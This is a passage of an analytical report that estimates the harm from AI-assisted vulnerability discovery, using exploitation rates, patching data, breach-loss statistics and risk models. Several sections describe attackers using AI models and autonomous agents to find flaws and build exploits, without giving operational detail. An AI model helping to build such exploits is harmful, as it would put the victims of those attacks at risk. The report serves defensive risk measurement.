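Each interval is the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the count. The first interval includes VulnCheck's overall ratio of 1.4%, so there is no sign that attackers treated these AI-found flaws differently from others. But the interval is wide enough that AI-found flaws could be exploited at anywhere from little more than half the usual rate to one and a half times that rate.

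The 14 include flaws in Windows, Linux, BeyondTrust's remote-access products, the publishing system Ghost and the server-management tool Chef. Attackers used four of them against VulnCheck's decoy computers.

The Anthropic result looks more reassuring. At a 1.4% share, we would expect about 6.2 of the 442 flaws to be exploited. If the flaws were independent, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be:

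e^−6.2 × (1 + 6.2 + 6.2² ÷ 2) ≈ 0.05

A result this low would happen by chance about one time in 20, which is some evidence that attackers use Anthropic's discoveries less than the average flaw. But the comparison is unfair because the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws that have been public for years, while Anthropic's are new.

Suppose the 442 flaws had been public for three months on average. The age-by-age rates from early 2026 suggest that attackers use about 0.65% of ordinary CVEs in their first three months, or about 2.9 of 442. The chance of attackers using two or fewer would then be about 45%, so after this rough allowance for follow-up time, the result is close to what we would expect from any other 442 CVEs.

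One of the two exploited flaws is in Ghost and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. The other, CVE-2026-61500, wasn't on Anthropic's public list of CVEs on November 2. VulnCheck traced almost twice as many CVEs to Anthropic as the 230 on the dashboard because it also looks for credits in CVE records, security advisories and changes to the Linux code.

### What a low share can't tell us

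If attackers exploit few of the flaws that AI finds, the flaws may be of little use to them, or defenders may have repaired them in time. The exploited share is the same in both cases, but the first suggests that AI discovery does little to change the risk, while the second suggests that it prevents attacks.

For example, suppose an AI tool finds 1,000 flaws, 30 of which attackers would otherwise have found and used within two years. If maintainers repair all 1,000 and most people install the patches, attackers might use only five. The search would have prevented the use of 25 flaws, but the exploited share would be only 0.5%, which could be mistaken for proof that the flaws were unimportant.

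A fairer test would match each AI-found flaw with human-found flaws of similar severity in the same product, published in the same month. Both groups would then have similar patches, users and follow-up time, so a difference in exploitation would more likely reflect the flaws themselves. Even this test couldn't measure how many attacks AI prevented, because both groups consist of flaws that somebody disclosed.

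There is also no complete record of which flaws AI found. According to Google's GTIG, CVE records have no standard way to credit AI, and cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. Even the finder's own records can be incomplete. In June, Garrity found that only 14 entries in Anthropic's ledger listed a CVE, although all 27 fixed flaws had one.

The 1,061 flaws equal only about 3% of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, and the true number of AI-assisted discoveries may be many times larger. The exploited share could be higher or lower among the missing flaws. Researchers may look more closely at who found a flaw once attackers start using it, which would make exploited flaws more likely to be credited to AI and raise the measured share. But the count would miss flaws found by researchers who quietly use AI to search commercial products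 that attackers like, which could lower the measured share.

What Anthropic chose to search also affects the result. Its public list on November 2 had 95 CVEs, and 37 of them were in three programs: the encryption library wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. Only four were in content management systems, the category that accounted for a third of VulnCheck's newly exploited flaws. If a model searched WordPress plugins for six months, the share of its discoveries that were exploited might be very different.

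PHP2Shell, which OpenAI credited to AI, is missing from both of VulnCheck's comparisons because the first ended mid-year and the second covered only Anthropic.

The largest gap in VulnCheck's figures is flaws that attackers find with AI. If criminals use AI to find a flaw and then exploit it, the CVE usually comes from the supplier or from the investigators who noticed the attack, and the record doesn't have to mention AI. The figures therefore cover flaws that defenders found with AI, and can't be used to estimate how many flaws attackers are finding with it.

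### Google's profile of AI-found flaws

*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports GTIG's analysis of flaws disclosed from January 2025 to August 2026. Half of the flaws GTIG identified as probably found by AI could lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on somebody else's computer, compared with 26% of other flaws.

GTIG also gives flaws its own risk ratings, which differ from the usual severity scores:

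| GTIG's rating | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Above medium | About 3% | About 3% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the first two. AI-found flaws were much more likely to be medium risk and less likely to be low risk, but the share above medium was about the same. That share matters because exploitation has shifted toward high-risk flaws. GTIG rated 28 of the 127 flaws it saw exploited in 2025 as high risk, and 75 of the 141 in the first eight months of 2026. So the headline "the ones attackers want" fits the code-execution figures better than the risk ratings.

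GTIG wrote that the difference "largely likely reflects how research programs scope and deploy these systems." Companies tend to use AI to search infrastructure and the boundaries that protect sensitive access, where flaws are serious no matter who finds them.

Choice of target could explain the whole difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60% of flaws in server software allow remote code execution and only 15% of flaws in other software do, whether a person or an AI finds them. If 25% of the flaws that people find are in servers, the overall share for people is 26%. If 78% of the flaws that AI finds are in servers, its overall share is 50%. The AI's share is higher in this example only because it searches servers more.

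The cause of the difference matters for forecasting, though it hardly matters to attackers, since a serious flaw is useful to them regardless of why someone looked for it. If the choice of targets explains the difference, the 50% could fall as people start to use AI on ordinary software, and it is weak evidence about flaws in programs that nobody has searched yet.

GTIG's profile and VulnCheck's exploitation figures can both be right. Suppose attackers are three times as likely to use a flaw that allows remote code execution as one that doesn't. If half the flaws in a group allowed it, the group's exploited share would be about 32% higher than if 26% did. That would raise a share of 1.4% to about 1.8%, which is well inside the interval around VulnCheck's 1.3%. A sample with 14 exploited flaws is too small to detect such a difference.

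### A flaw that AI found and attackers used within four days

Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust software that IT staff use to control other people's computers remotely. The flaw, CVE-2026-1731, let an attacker take over the software without logging in. GTIG saw one group exploit it within four days of its public disclosure in February 2026, and another five groups within seven days. The groups used the flaw to get into selected organizations, where they gained further control, stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency.

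The flaw had nearly everything attackers look for. They could exploit it over a network without a password, and the software gave them a way into many other machines. The number of groups suggests that word of a valuable flaw can spread quickly after disclosure.

The case is good evidence that AI can find flaws that attackers want, but weaker evidence that AI increased the harm. Attackers may have learned of the flaw only because its discovery led to a public announcement, in which case the victims were worse off in the short run. But if another attacker would have found it a few months later and used it secretly, the early discovery may have prevented something worse. No one can observe what would have happened without the AI's discovery.

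The case also does not show whether the attackers used AI themselves. Skilled people have often built an exploit without it in a few days when they had a public description and a patch to study.

### Exploits that attackers built with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. Several prominent criminal groups had planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. The exploit bypassed the second proof of identity that two-factor authentication requires after a password, so the attackers would still have needed valid passwords.

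GTIG had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Part of its evidence was that the code contained long, teaching-style comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These features are convincing evidence that AI wrote the code, but less direct evidence that it found the flaw, because someone who found the flaw by hand could have asked a model to write the exploit. GTIG also noted that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a kind that language models can recognize and older automated tools often miss.

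GTIG told the supplier, which released a patch, and said that its discovery may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' own errors had probably interfered with the exploit as well. The criminals had a working exploit, but nobody has reported any victims, so the case would add nothing to an estimate of past damage. It does show that criminals were trying to use AI in this way.

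State groups were interested too. GTIG saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive requests to an AI model to analyze known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. GTIG thought it would be impractical to build up such a collection of exploits without AI. This suggests that AI increased the group's capacity, but GTIG didn't say how many of the exploits the group used.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported in November that GTIG had found a server on which several AI agents worked together to turn newly released patches for popular web applications into attacks. The agents identified the flaw that a patch repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it without human involvement. GTIG said this was the first quarter in which it had seen attackers automate discovery and exploitation to that extent.

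The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The configuration file included a note calling the system a "pilot." The stolen data makes this stronger evidence of real harm than the May case. It still doesn't establish how much the AI contributed, because the server also held password-guessing tools, which could have produced some or all of the data.

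Other attackers are using AI tools designed for security testing. On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one such tool, ARTEX, since at least August against organizations in finance, government, defense, healthcare, energy and other fields. GTIG found that these tools can exploit simple flaws and adapt as they go, but "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Attackers don't need much stealth when they can aim a tool at thousands of poorly monitored systems, so the lack of stealth protects large companies more than small ones.

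If a person finds a flaw and an attacker then uses AI to build an exploit from the patch, VulnCheck's figures don't count the attack as exploitation of an AI-found flaw. The exploited share of AI-found flaws could stay near 1% even if AI caused a large increase in attacks on other flaws. Starting from a patch may already be the more common route, given GTIG's view that n-days drove most of 2026's growth in exploitation.

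Much of what AI produces for attackers also fails. GTIG described many AI-written exploits "that are claimed to work but don't," which waste both attackers' and defenders' time. To measure AI's part in exploitation, investigators would have to record, for each real break-in, whether the exploit worked, whether AI helped write it, and how soon after the patch the exploit appeared. The public cases so far are too few, and depend too much on what GTIG happened to find, to estimate how often AI plays a part.

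## Estimating the damage once exploitation begins

Catalogs of exploited flaws don't record how many victims each flaw had or what they lost. Estimating the damage takes four more numbers:

loss = reachable systems × fraction unpatched × fraction attacked × loss per victim

Reachable systems here include patched ones, because the second factor accounts for patching. The fraction attacked is the share of unpatched systems that attackers break into. Two invented flaws show how far apart the results can be, if each system belongs to a different organization:

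| | Flaw in a niche reporting tool | Flaw in a popular VPN gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable systems | 200 | 50,000 |
| Fraction unpatched | 40% | 60% |
| Fraction attacked | 1% | 10% |
| Expected victims | 0.8 | 3,000 |
| Loss per victim | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Expected loss | $64,000 | $240 million |

The largest difference in any one factor is 250 to 1, but the factors multiply, so the expected losses differ by 3,750 to 1. If attackers chose targets independently, there would be about a 45% chance that the first flaw harmed nobody.

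Scans of the public internet can help estimate the first two factors. Garrity used them to find computers still vulnerable to flaws first exploited in early 2026. The fraction attacked is harder to estimate because it depends on how many groups get hold of the exploit. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) points out that Chinese espionage groups have become better at distributing exploits among otherwise separate groups, which shortens the time between disclosure and mass exploitation.

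### Why measures of time to exploit conflict

Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known exploitation. It is negative for zero-days. Recent measures of it seem to contradict each other:

- Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gave Mandiant's estimate for 2025 as a mean of −7 days, counted from the release of the patch.
- Garrity reported that VulnCheck's median, counted from the publication of the CVE, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.
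- Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reported Rapid7's results for the third quarter of 2026. The average was three days from public disclosure.

All three can be right. Suppose attackers have exploited five flaws, and each flaw's disclosure, CVE and patch came out on the same day.

| Flaw | First known exploitation |
|---|---|
| A | 20 days before the patch |
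| B | 6 days after |
| C | 80 days after |
| D | 400 days after |
| E | 1,500 days after |

The result depends on which flaws an analyst includes and how the analyst summarizes them:

| Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, which investigators found in break-ins at large companies | Mean | −7 days |
| A, B and C, the flaws disclosed in the past three months | Share exploited within a week | 67% |
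| All five | Median | 80 days |
| All five | Mean | 393 days |

One flaw can change a mean a lot. If investigators learned that attackers had started using flaw A 60 days before the patch, the mean for A and B would fall to −27 days, but the median for all five would stay at 80 days. A sample of recently disclosed flaws also excludes slow exploitation, because a flaw disclosed last month can't yet have been exploited after 400 days.

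The real samples differ in similar ways. VulnCheck's median covers all 495 flaws first exploited in the half-year, including some that had been public for years. Rapid7's figures cover 43 flaws of high or critical severity, so its 71% is about 31 flaws. Google's threat researchers, who count mostly zero-days, measured a mean of 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

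The mean of −7 days doesn't by itself establish that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released," as Kutscher concluded. The mean would also be −7 if attackers used one flaw 160 days before its patch and nine others 10 days after theirs. A high proportion of the flaws Google tracks are zero-days, which supports Kutscher's reading for those flaws. But in VulnCheck's wider catalog, attackers had used only 23% of the flaws by the day the CVE came out, down from 29% in 2025.

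Even that 23% isn't a count of zero-days. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that attackers exploit some flaws after a public advisory but before a CVE is published. The time to exploit for such a flaw is negative when measured from the CVE but positive when measured from the advisory.

The measured time to exploitation also depends on the end date used. Rapid7 (2026) reported that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its listing in CISA's catalog fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 days in 2025. A listing can come well after the first attack, so this interval partly measures how quickly CISA responds.

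Garrity's breakdown by age suggests that the fall in VulnCheck's median reflects a more limited change than a general speed-up by attackers. About 38% of the exploited flaws had evidence of exploitation within 31 days in both periods. The share exploited between one month and one year rose from 26% to about 32%, which pulled the median down. A larger supply of recent flaws could cause some of that rise even if attackers took as long to exploit each flaw as before.

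All these figures describe only flaws that attackers eventually used, so Rapid7's 71% can't be applied to every new flaw a company has. If a company had 1,000 new flaws, attackers would use about six of them in the first month at VulnCheck's rate for the first half of 2026, not 710 within a week.

### How quickly organizations patch

The data on patching is less ambiguous, and patching got worse in 2025. The telecom company Verizon publishes an annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) based on cases from almost a hundred contributors. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The typical organization also had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

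Qualys, which makes software that tracks vulnerabilities, gave Verizon more than a billion patching records, each covering one flaw on one system. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reported that 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9% seemed likely to stay open indefinitely.

Abbasi also reported that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing the case was unchanged at nine days. That is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because Verizon measured how long organizations took to fix every affected computer. A company with 1,000 affected computers might fix a typical one in nine days but take six weeks to fix the last.

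Abbasi blamed the slowdown on volume. The number of cases linked to CISA's catalog rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, although some of that growth may come from Qualys monitoring more computers. Organizations patched 30% more cases before CISA listed the vulnerabilities in 2025 than in 2024, but those early fixes fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total. Abbasi concluded that only automated patching can keep up. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the slowdown also appears in Verizon's figures.

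Almost all this data predates the 2026 surge in disclosures. CISA's catalog has since grown faster, so patching has probably slowed further unless automation has offset that growth.

In directive BOD 26-04, issued on June 10, CISA (2026) stopped treating every exploited flaw as equally urgent and told federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer work on lower-risk ones. Inside Privacy reported that CISA made the change partly because AI had increased the number of known flaws and shortened the time available to fix them.

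The deadline for fixing a flaw depends on how many of the directive's four risk factors it meets. One of these is exposure to the internet. CyberScoop reported that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. According to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*, other flaws get 14 or 60 days, and the least risky can wait for the next scheduled upgrade.

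FedRAMP (2026), the US program that approves cloud services for government use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by December 7, 2026. Most private companies have no such deadline.

Three days is far shorter than Verizon's median of 43 days, though the two figures cover different groups of flaws. Checking for intruders matters because a patch doesn't remove attackers who are already inside. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them.

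### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time when attackers have a working exploit and a given system is still unpatched. AI could increase the damage by lengthening this window, even if it doesn't increase the number of exploited flaws.

Suppose 10,000 systems have the same flaw, and operators patch them along this curve, where t is the number of days since the patch came out:

fraction unpatched = 0.09 + 0.91 × e^(−0.0447t)

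To match Abbasi's figures, the curve leaves 35% of vulnerable systems unpatched after 28 days and 9% in the long run. It counts days from the patch date, which is a simplification because Abbasi counted from CISA's listing. Suppose also that attackers break into 1% of the remaining vulnerable systems each day. The table compares the same exploit arriving at three different times. The average exposure includes systems patched before the exploit arrived, which count as zero.

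| Exploit arrives | Systems unpatched on arrival | Average exposure by day 90 | Systems compromised by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the patch | 3,280 | 10 days | About 820 |
| 3 days after the patch | 8,860 | 25 days | About 1,960 |
| 7 days before the patch | 10,000 | 35 days | About 2,710 |

If attackers need three days instead of 30 to build the exploit, they compromise 2.4 times as many systems. A catalog would record one exploited flaw in either case, so a forecast based only on the number of exploited flaws would miss this effect.

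Faster exploits shift more of the harm onto organizations that are slow to patch but eventually do. When an exploit takes 30 days to arrive, about half the victims are systems that nobody ever patches. That share falls to just over a quarter when the exploit takes three days, and the rest are systems whose operators would have patched them eventually.

A strict patching deadline would help most with n-days. If every operator patched within three days, no vulnerable systems would remain when an exploit arrived on day three. The zero-day in the last row would still compromise about 700 to 950 systems, most of them before the patch existed.

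The constant 1% is the weakest assumption. Attackers often use a flaw just after its disclosure, as six groups did with the BeyondTrust flaw, and early attacks reach more unpatched systems. If most attacks come in the first days, the advantage of a three-day exploit over a 30-day one could be larger than in the table.

### How breaches begin

Exploiting vulnerabilities is now the most common known way to break into organizations, but only about a third of breaches start that way. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, while Mandiant's cases are from calendar year 2025. The Mandiant figures come from *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), except those for stolen credentials and earlier compromises, which SecurityWeek reported.

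| How attackers got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Deception | 22% (phishing 16%, pretexting 6%) | 17% (voice phishing 11%, email phishing 6%) |
| Access from an earlier compromise | Not listed | 10% |

Pretexting means building trust with an invented story, often over the phone. The two deception totals assume that no case appears under both types.

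Verizon's percentages exclude breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access, so 31% overstates the share of all breaches that begin with an exploited flaw. Judging by ComplexDiscovery's description, Mandiant's 32% appears to cover only cases in which investigators could identify how the attackers got in. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the most common starting point was an earlier compromise, at 30%. That compromise may itself have begun with an exploited flaw, after which one group handed its access to another.

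Stolen credentials look much more important in other data. Rapid7 attributed 43.9% of its 2025 incidents to valid accounts without multi-factor authentication. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), based mainly on publicly reported incidents, found misuse of valid accounts in 43% to 60% of cases over the past decade. Cyentia can record several techniques for one incident, so an incident in which the attacker exploits a flaw and uses a stolen password can count toward both. The results also depend on the mix of victims, since exploited flaws started 38% of breaches in manufacturing and 20% in healthcare in Verizon's data.

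These shares limit how much an increase in exploitation would raise the total number of breaches. At Verizon's 31%, a doubling of breaches through exploited flaws would raise the total by 31% if all other breaches stayed the same. The total would rise by less if some attackers switched from stolen passwords to exploits. Exploits' share of breaches can therefore grow because attackers have changed methods, without any increase in the number of victims.

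Both sets of cases ended before most of 2026's AI-assisted discoveries, so they are more useful as a baseline than as evidence of AI's effect. Rapid7 found that only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 described AI as part of an attack. That figure is a share of reports, not attacks, and investigators may not notice when an attacker has used AI.

### A few incidents cause most of the losses

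The loss per victim varies even more than the number of victims. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analyzed US cyber insurance claims from January 2019 to October 2025, about 38,000 of which had recorded losses. The Cyentia Institute used public records of losses from 2015 to 2024.

| | Insurance claims | Public records |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $83,000 | $603,000 |
| Large losses | Top 10% above $920,000; top 2.5% above $5 million | Top 5% above $32 million |
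| Mean loss | At least $1 million | $14 million |

Verizon withheld the exact mean, saying only that it has seven figures. Verizon's median is much lower than Cyentia Institute's, partly because insurers receive many small claims that never become public. Both sources understate some losses, because insurance covers only certain costs, up to a limit, and public records often miss indirect damage such as lost customers. Both datasets also include incidents that don't involve exploited flaws, such as fraud.

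In the public records, the mean loss is 23 times the median. Such losses are "heavy-tailed," meaning that very large ones are common enough to dominate the total. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, is a common model for them. Fitted to the Cyentia Institute's median and its threshold for the top 5%, it implies that the worst 5% of incidents cause about 78% of all losses and the worst 1% cause more than half. The fitted curve has a mean of about $11 million, below the actual $14 million, so the real concentration may be greater.

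One set of flaws can produce hundreds of victims. In 2025, attackers combined flaws in Microsoft SharePoint, which organizations use to store and share documents, into an exploit known as ToolShell. CyberScoop counted more than 400 compromised organizations in the first wave alone. Help Net Security reported that at least two groups used ToolShell before the patches came out in July and three more used it afterwards. One group used it to install ransomware. According to SecurityWeek, one of the flaws was among the three that attackers most often used to get into organizations in Mandiant's 2025 cases.

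Multiplying 400 victims by a typical loss gives very different totals:

| Loss per victim | Total for 400 victims |
|---|---|
| $83,000, the median insurance claim | $33 million |
| $1 million to $10 million, the range for the mean claim | $400 million to $4 billion |
| $14 million, the mean in public records | $5.6 billion |

The total has to be calculated from a mean, because the median doesn't reflect the size of the largest losses. But the $14 million is probably too high for a typical group of victims, since large losses are more likely to become public. Some of the 400 may also have lost secrets to spies without incurring a cost that an insurer would cover. The middle row is the most reasonable starting point, but its estimates span a factor of ten even before allowing for victims with no measurable loss.

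Larger organizations also tend to lose more. Verizon's median claim was about $38,000 for organizations with revenue below $25 million and $283,000 for those above $250 million. The worst 2.5% of claims from the large organizations exceeded $22 million. A flaw in software that mainly large companies use can therefore do far more financial damage than one that affects the same number of small businesses.

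Incidents that spread through shared software or suppliers have particularly heavy tails. Malware or serious bugs in widely used software caused only 2% of the claims in Verizon's data, but the worst 2.5% of those claims exceeded $100 million each. Even these amounts understate the victims' losses because coverage was limited. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*, the median cost of an extreme incident involving several organizations was $90 million.

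### Why the average flaw is a poor guide to the worst year

Losses from one flaw also tend to arrive together, because attackers who exploit a popular product can hit many organizations in the same month. Those organizations then compete for the same investigators to help them recover. Verizon saw an unusual rise in the largest insurance losses in 2023 and suggested that ransomware campaigns using zero-days may have contributed. It also found that claims on "excess" policies, which pay only after another policy reaches its limit, more than doubled that year. Both findings are consistent with losses arriving together, but the claims data doesn't identify the flaws involved.

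The average damage per flaw doesn't show how much of the total comes from rare, very large losses. In an invented example, attackers begin using 1,000 flaws a year. Of these, 990 cause $1 million of damage each and ten cause $100 million each, for a total of about $2 billion. Each of the 1,000 flaws also has a 1-in-5,000 chance of leading to a disaster that costs another $10 billion.

Disasters add an average of $2 billion a year, which brings the expected annual loss to $4 billion, or $4 million per flaw. But the loss would be $2 billion in the roughly 82% of years without a disaster, and at least $12 billion in the other 18%.

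Past data could easily make the risk look smaller than it is. A forecaster with two years of records would have a 67% chance of seeing no disaster, and in that case would calculate average damage of $2 million per flaw, half the true figure.

Suppose AI doubles the number of exploited flaws to 2,000. If the extra flaws are all in obscure software and cause $1 million of damage each, the annual loss rises by $1 billion and the chance of a disaster stays at 18%. If they are instead as dangerous as the original 1,000, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 33%. AI could also make a disaster more likely without increasing the number of exploited flaws, by giving attackers a working exploit while most systems are still unpatched.

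## Building and scoring a forecast

Forecasting the harm from AI vulnerability discovery means combining test results, counts of exploited flaws and loss data, but some of the links between them have not been measured. Two groups of researchers have tried to estimate the missing links using structured expert judgment. Their methods estimate the risk from particular kinds of attack, so predicting how many flaws attackers will exploit also requires an assumption about how attackers respond when more flaws become public.

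### SaferAI's pilot study

The nonprofit SaferAI began with a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It describes a criminal group that sends deceptive emails to a large US company, installs malware and then steals data or money. The scenario has six parts: the number of such groups, their attempts per year, the chance that the emails work, the chance that the malware works, the chance that the group then gets what it wants, and the damage. The pilot covered only the malware step.

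The experts' evidence came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked the experts to estimate the group's chance of success if that was the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve. The experts knew that forecasters had put the group's chance without AI at 25%. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it and revised it.

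The average answers implied a chance of 30% to 35% with the AI models of the time and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The evidence is thin because only seven experts answered every question in a two-hour workshop, they disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question.

### Nine complete attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine complete attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each uses the same formula:

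expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divided it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of what attackers do, such as getting into a system, gaining more privileges and moving to other computers. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so they multiplied the steps' chances of success.

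Small improvements at each step therefore compound. In a hypothetical attack with six steps that each work 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 4.7% of the time. If AI raises each step to 70%, the attack succeeds 11.8% of the time, or 2.5 times as often. If AI also doubles the number of attackers, expected losses rise to five times the original level.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one of the nine attacks, ransomware against a small business. Each answered 50 questions, covering ten parts of the attack at five levels of AI ability. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. After a group discussion, they answered again.

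The researchers turned each answer into a probability curve. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each part of the attack from that expert's curves, and multiplied the values. It repeated this many times to produce a range of yearly losses, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

For the other eight attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. On the ransomware attack, which humans also estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's, so the results for the other eight attacks may be much too low.

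With the AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine attacks and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attributed the decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than those for attacks without AI, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. The researchers advised against using the exact figures for decisions.

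AI progress has already overtaken part of the study. Its most advanced case assumed an AI model that could solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench. The simulations date from October 2025, when the best result on Cybench was 55%. Epoch AI judged that Claude Mythos Preview, released six months later, had essentially reached the maximum score.

### A Bayesian alternative and the main objections

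*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes using the same kind of mathematics for a different purpose: to estimate when the risk from an AI model becomes intolerable, so that developers and regulators know when to act. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. The probabilities come from benchmarks, tests by hired attackers and other evidence, and are updated as new evidence arrives.

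SaferAI also models attacks as Bayesian networks, but it follows one attack from start to finish. The newer proposal covers the wider system, including defenses. Its worked example is phishing. It lists the variables to measure but does not propose a definitive threshold.

The approach becomes unwieldy as a network grows. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

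Several of the same researchers joined SaferAI staff and others for a workshop with 22 experts. Their report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), raised objections that apply to both methods.

Most risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack requires six steps, and each has an equal chance of working 50% or 80% of the time, depending on how good the AI turns out to be. The attack succeeds 7.5% of the time on average if the steps vary independently, but 13.9% if the AI is either good at all six or bad at all six. SaferAI's method accounts for some of this dependence because it ties the steps to benchmark scores and takes all the values in each run from one expert.

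The experts also worried that the models represent a fixed moment, whereas attackers launch more attacks when an attack pays well and defenders spend more when losses rise. A set of chosen scenarios also leaves out other attacks, so its total is probably closer to a lower bound on the risk than to a best estimate.

Some critics would rather ask experts to estimate the total damage directly. They argue that experts can then consider everything important, including defenders' reactions, while a formula hides its designer's assumptions. The main reply is that experts answering a broad question may be imagining different attacks, so it is hard to tell what they disagree about. Using both methods and investigating any large gap between their estimates would be better than relying on either alone.

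Nobody has shown that these methods predict real losses, which is their most serious weakness. Jackson and colleagues suggested running several models with different assumptions and comparing or averaging the results, as weather forecasters do. This is useful for vulnerabilities too, because the evidence doesn't clearly favor one account of how attackers respond to new disclosures.

### What happens when disclosures double

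Neither method takes the number of disclosed flaws as an input. Three simple models make different predictions about what happens if that number doubles:

- **Constant share.** Attackers use the same percentage of flaws as before, so the number of exploited flaws doubles and the share stays level.
- **Attacker capacity.** Attackers can only make use of so many flaws. The number exploited stays level and the share halves. Attackers may switch to better flaws, so the damage could still rise.
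- **Defenders first.** Defenders find and repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. The number exploited falls, and the share falls by more than half.

To compare these predictions with data from periods when disclosures didn't exactly double, suppose that exploited flaws grow in line with CVEs raised to a power, b. The constant-share model implies that b is 1, the attacker-capacity model that it is 0, and the defenders-first model that it is negative. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, CVEs grew 45% and exploited flaws grew 10%:

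b = ln 1.10 ÷ ln 1.45 ≈ 0.26

A doubling of CVEs would then multiply exploited flaws by 2^0.26, or about 1.2. The same calculation gives different answers for other counts:

| Count | Growth in CVEs | Growth in exploited flaws | Implied effect of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous half-year | 45% | 10% | +20% |
| VulnCheck, exploited within 31 days, first half of 2026 against first half of 2025 | 48% | 3% | +6% |
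| CISA, through September 2026 against a year earlier | 105% | 37% | +36% |
| Microsoft's own flaws, through November 2026 against 2025 | 370% | −9% | −4% |

The broad counts fall between the constant-share and attacker-capacity models, but closer to attacker capacity. Google's much smaller count rose roughly in line with disclosures, which makes it the main evidence for a constant share. The Microsoft figures fit the attacker-capacity model best, but they mostly cover attacks that were already known when the patch came out.

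The evidence for the defenders-first model is weak so far. If the model is right, the first sign should be a fall in the number of flaws that attackers exploit before disclosure. Garrity's percentages imply that about 256 flaws were exploited on or before the day of publication in 2025, an average of 128 per half-year, and about 116 in the first half of 2026. That is a small fall, and Google's monthly count of zero-days rose.

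The estimate of b could be too high or too low. CISA's additions had already grown 30% in 2025, before most of the surge in CVEs, so some of the later growth might have happened anyway, which would make the true effect of disclosures smaller. But many of 2026's flaws have been public for only a few weeks, and later exploitation of them could make the effect larger.

### Does dense searching favor defenders?

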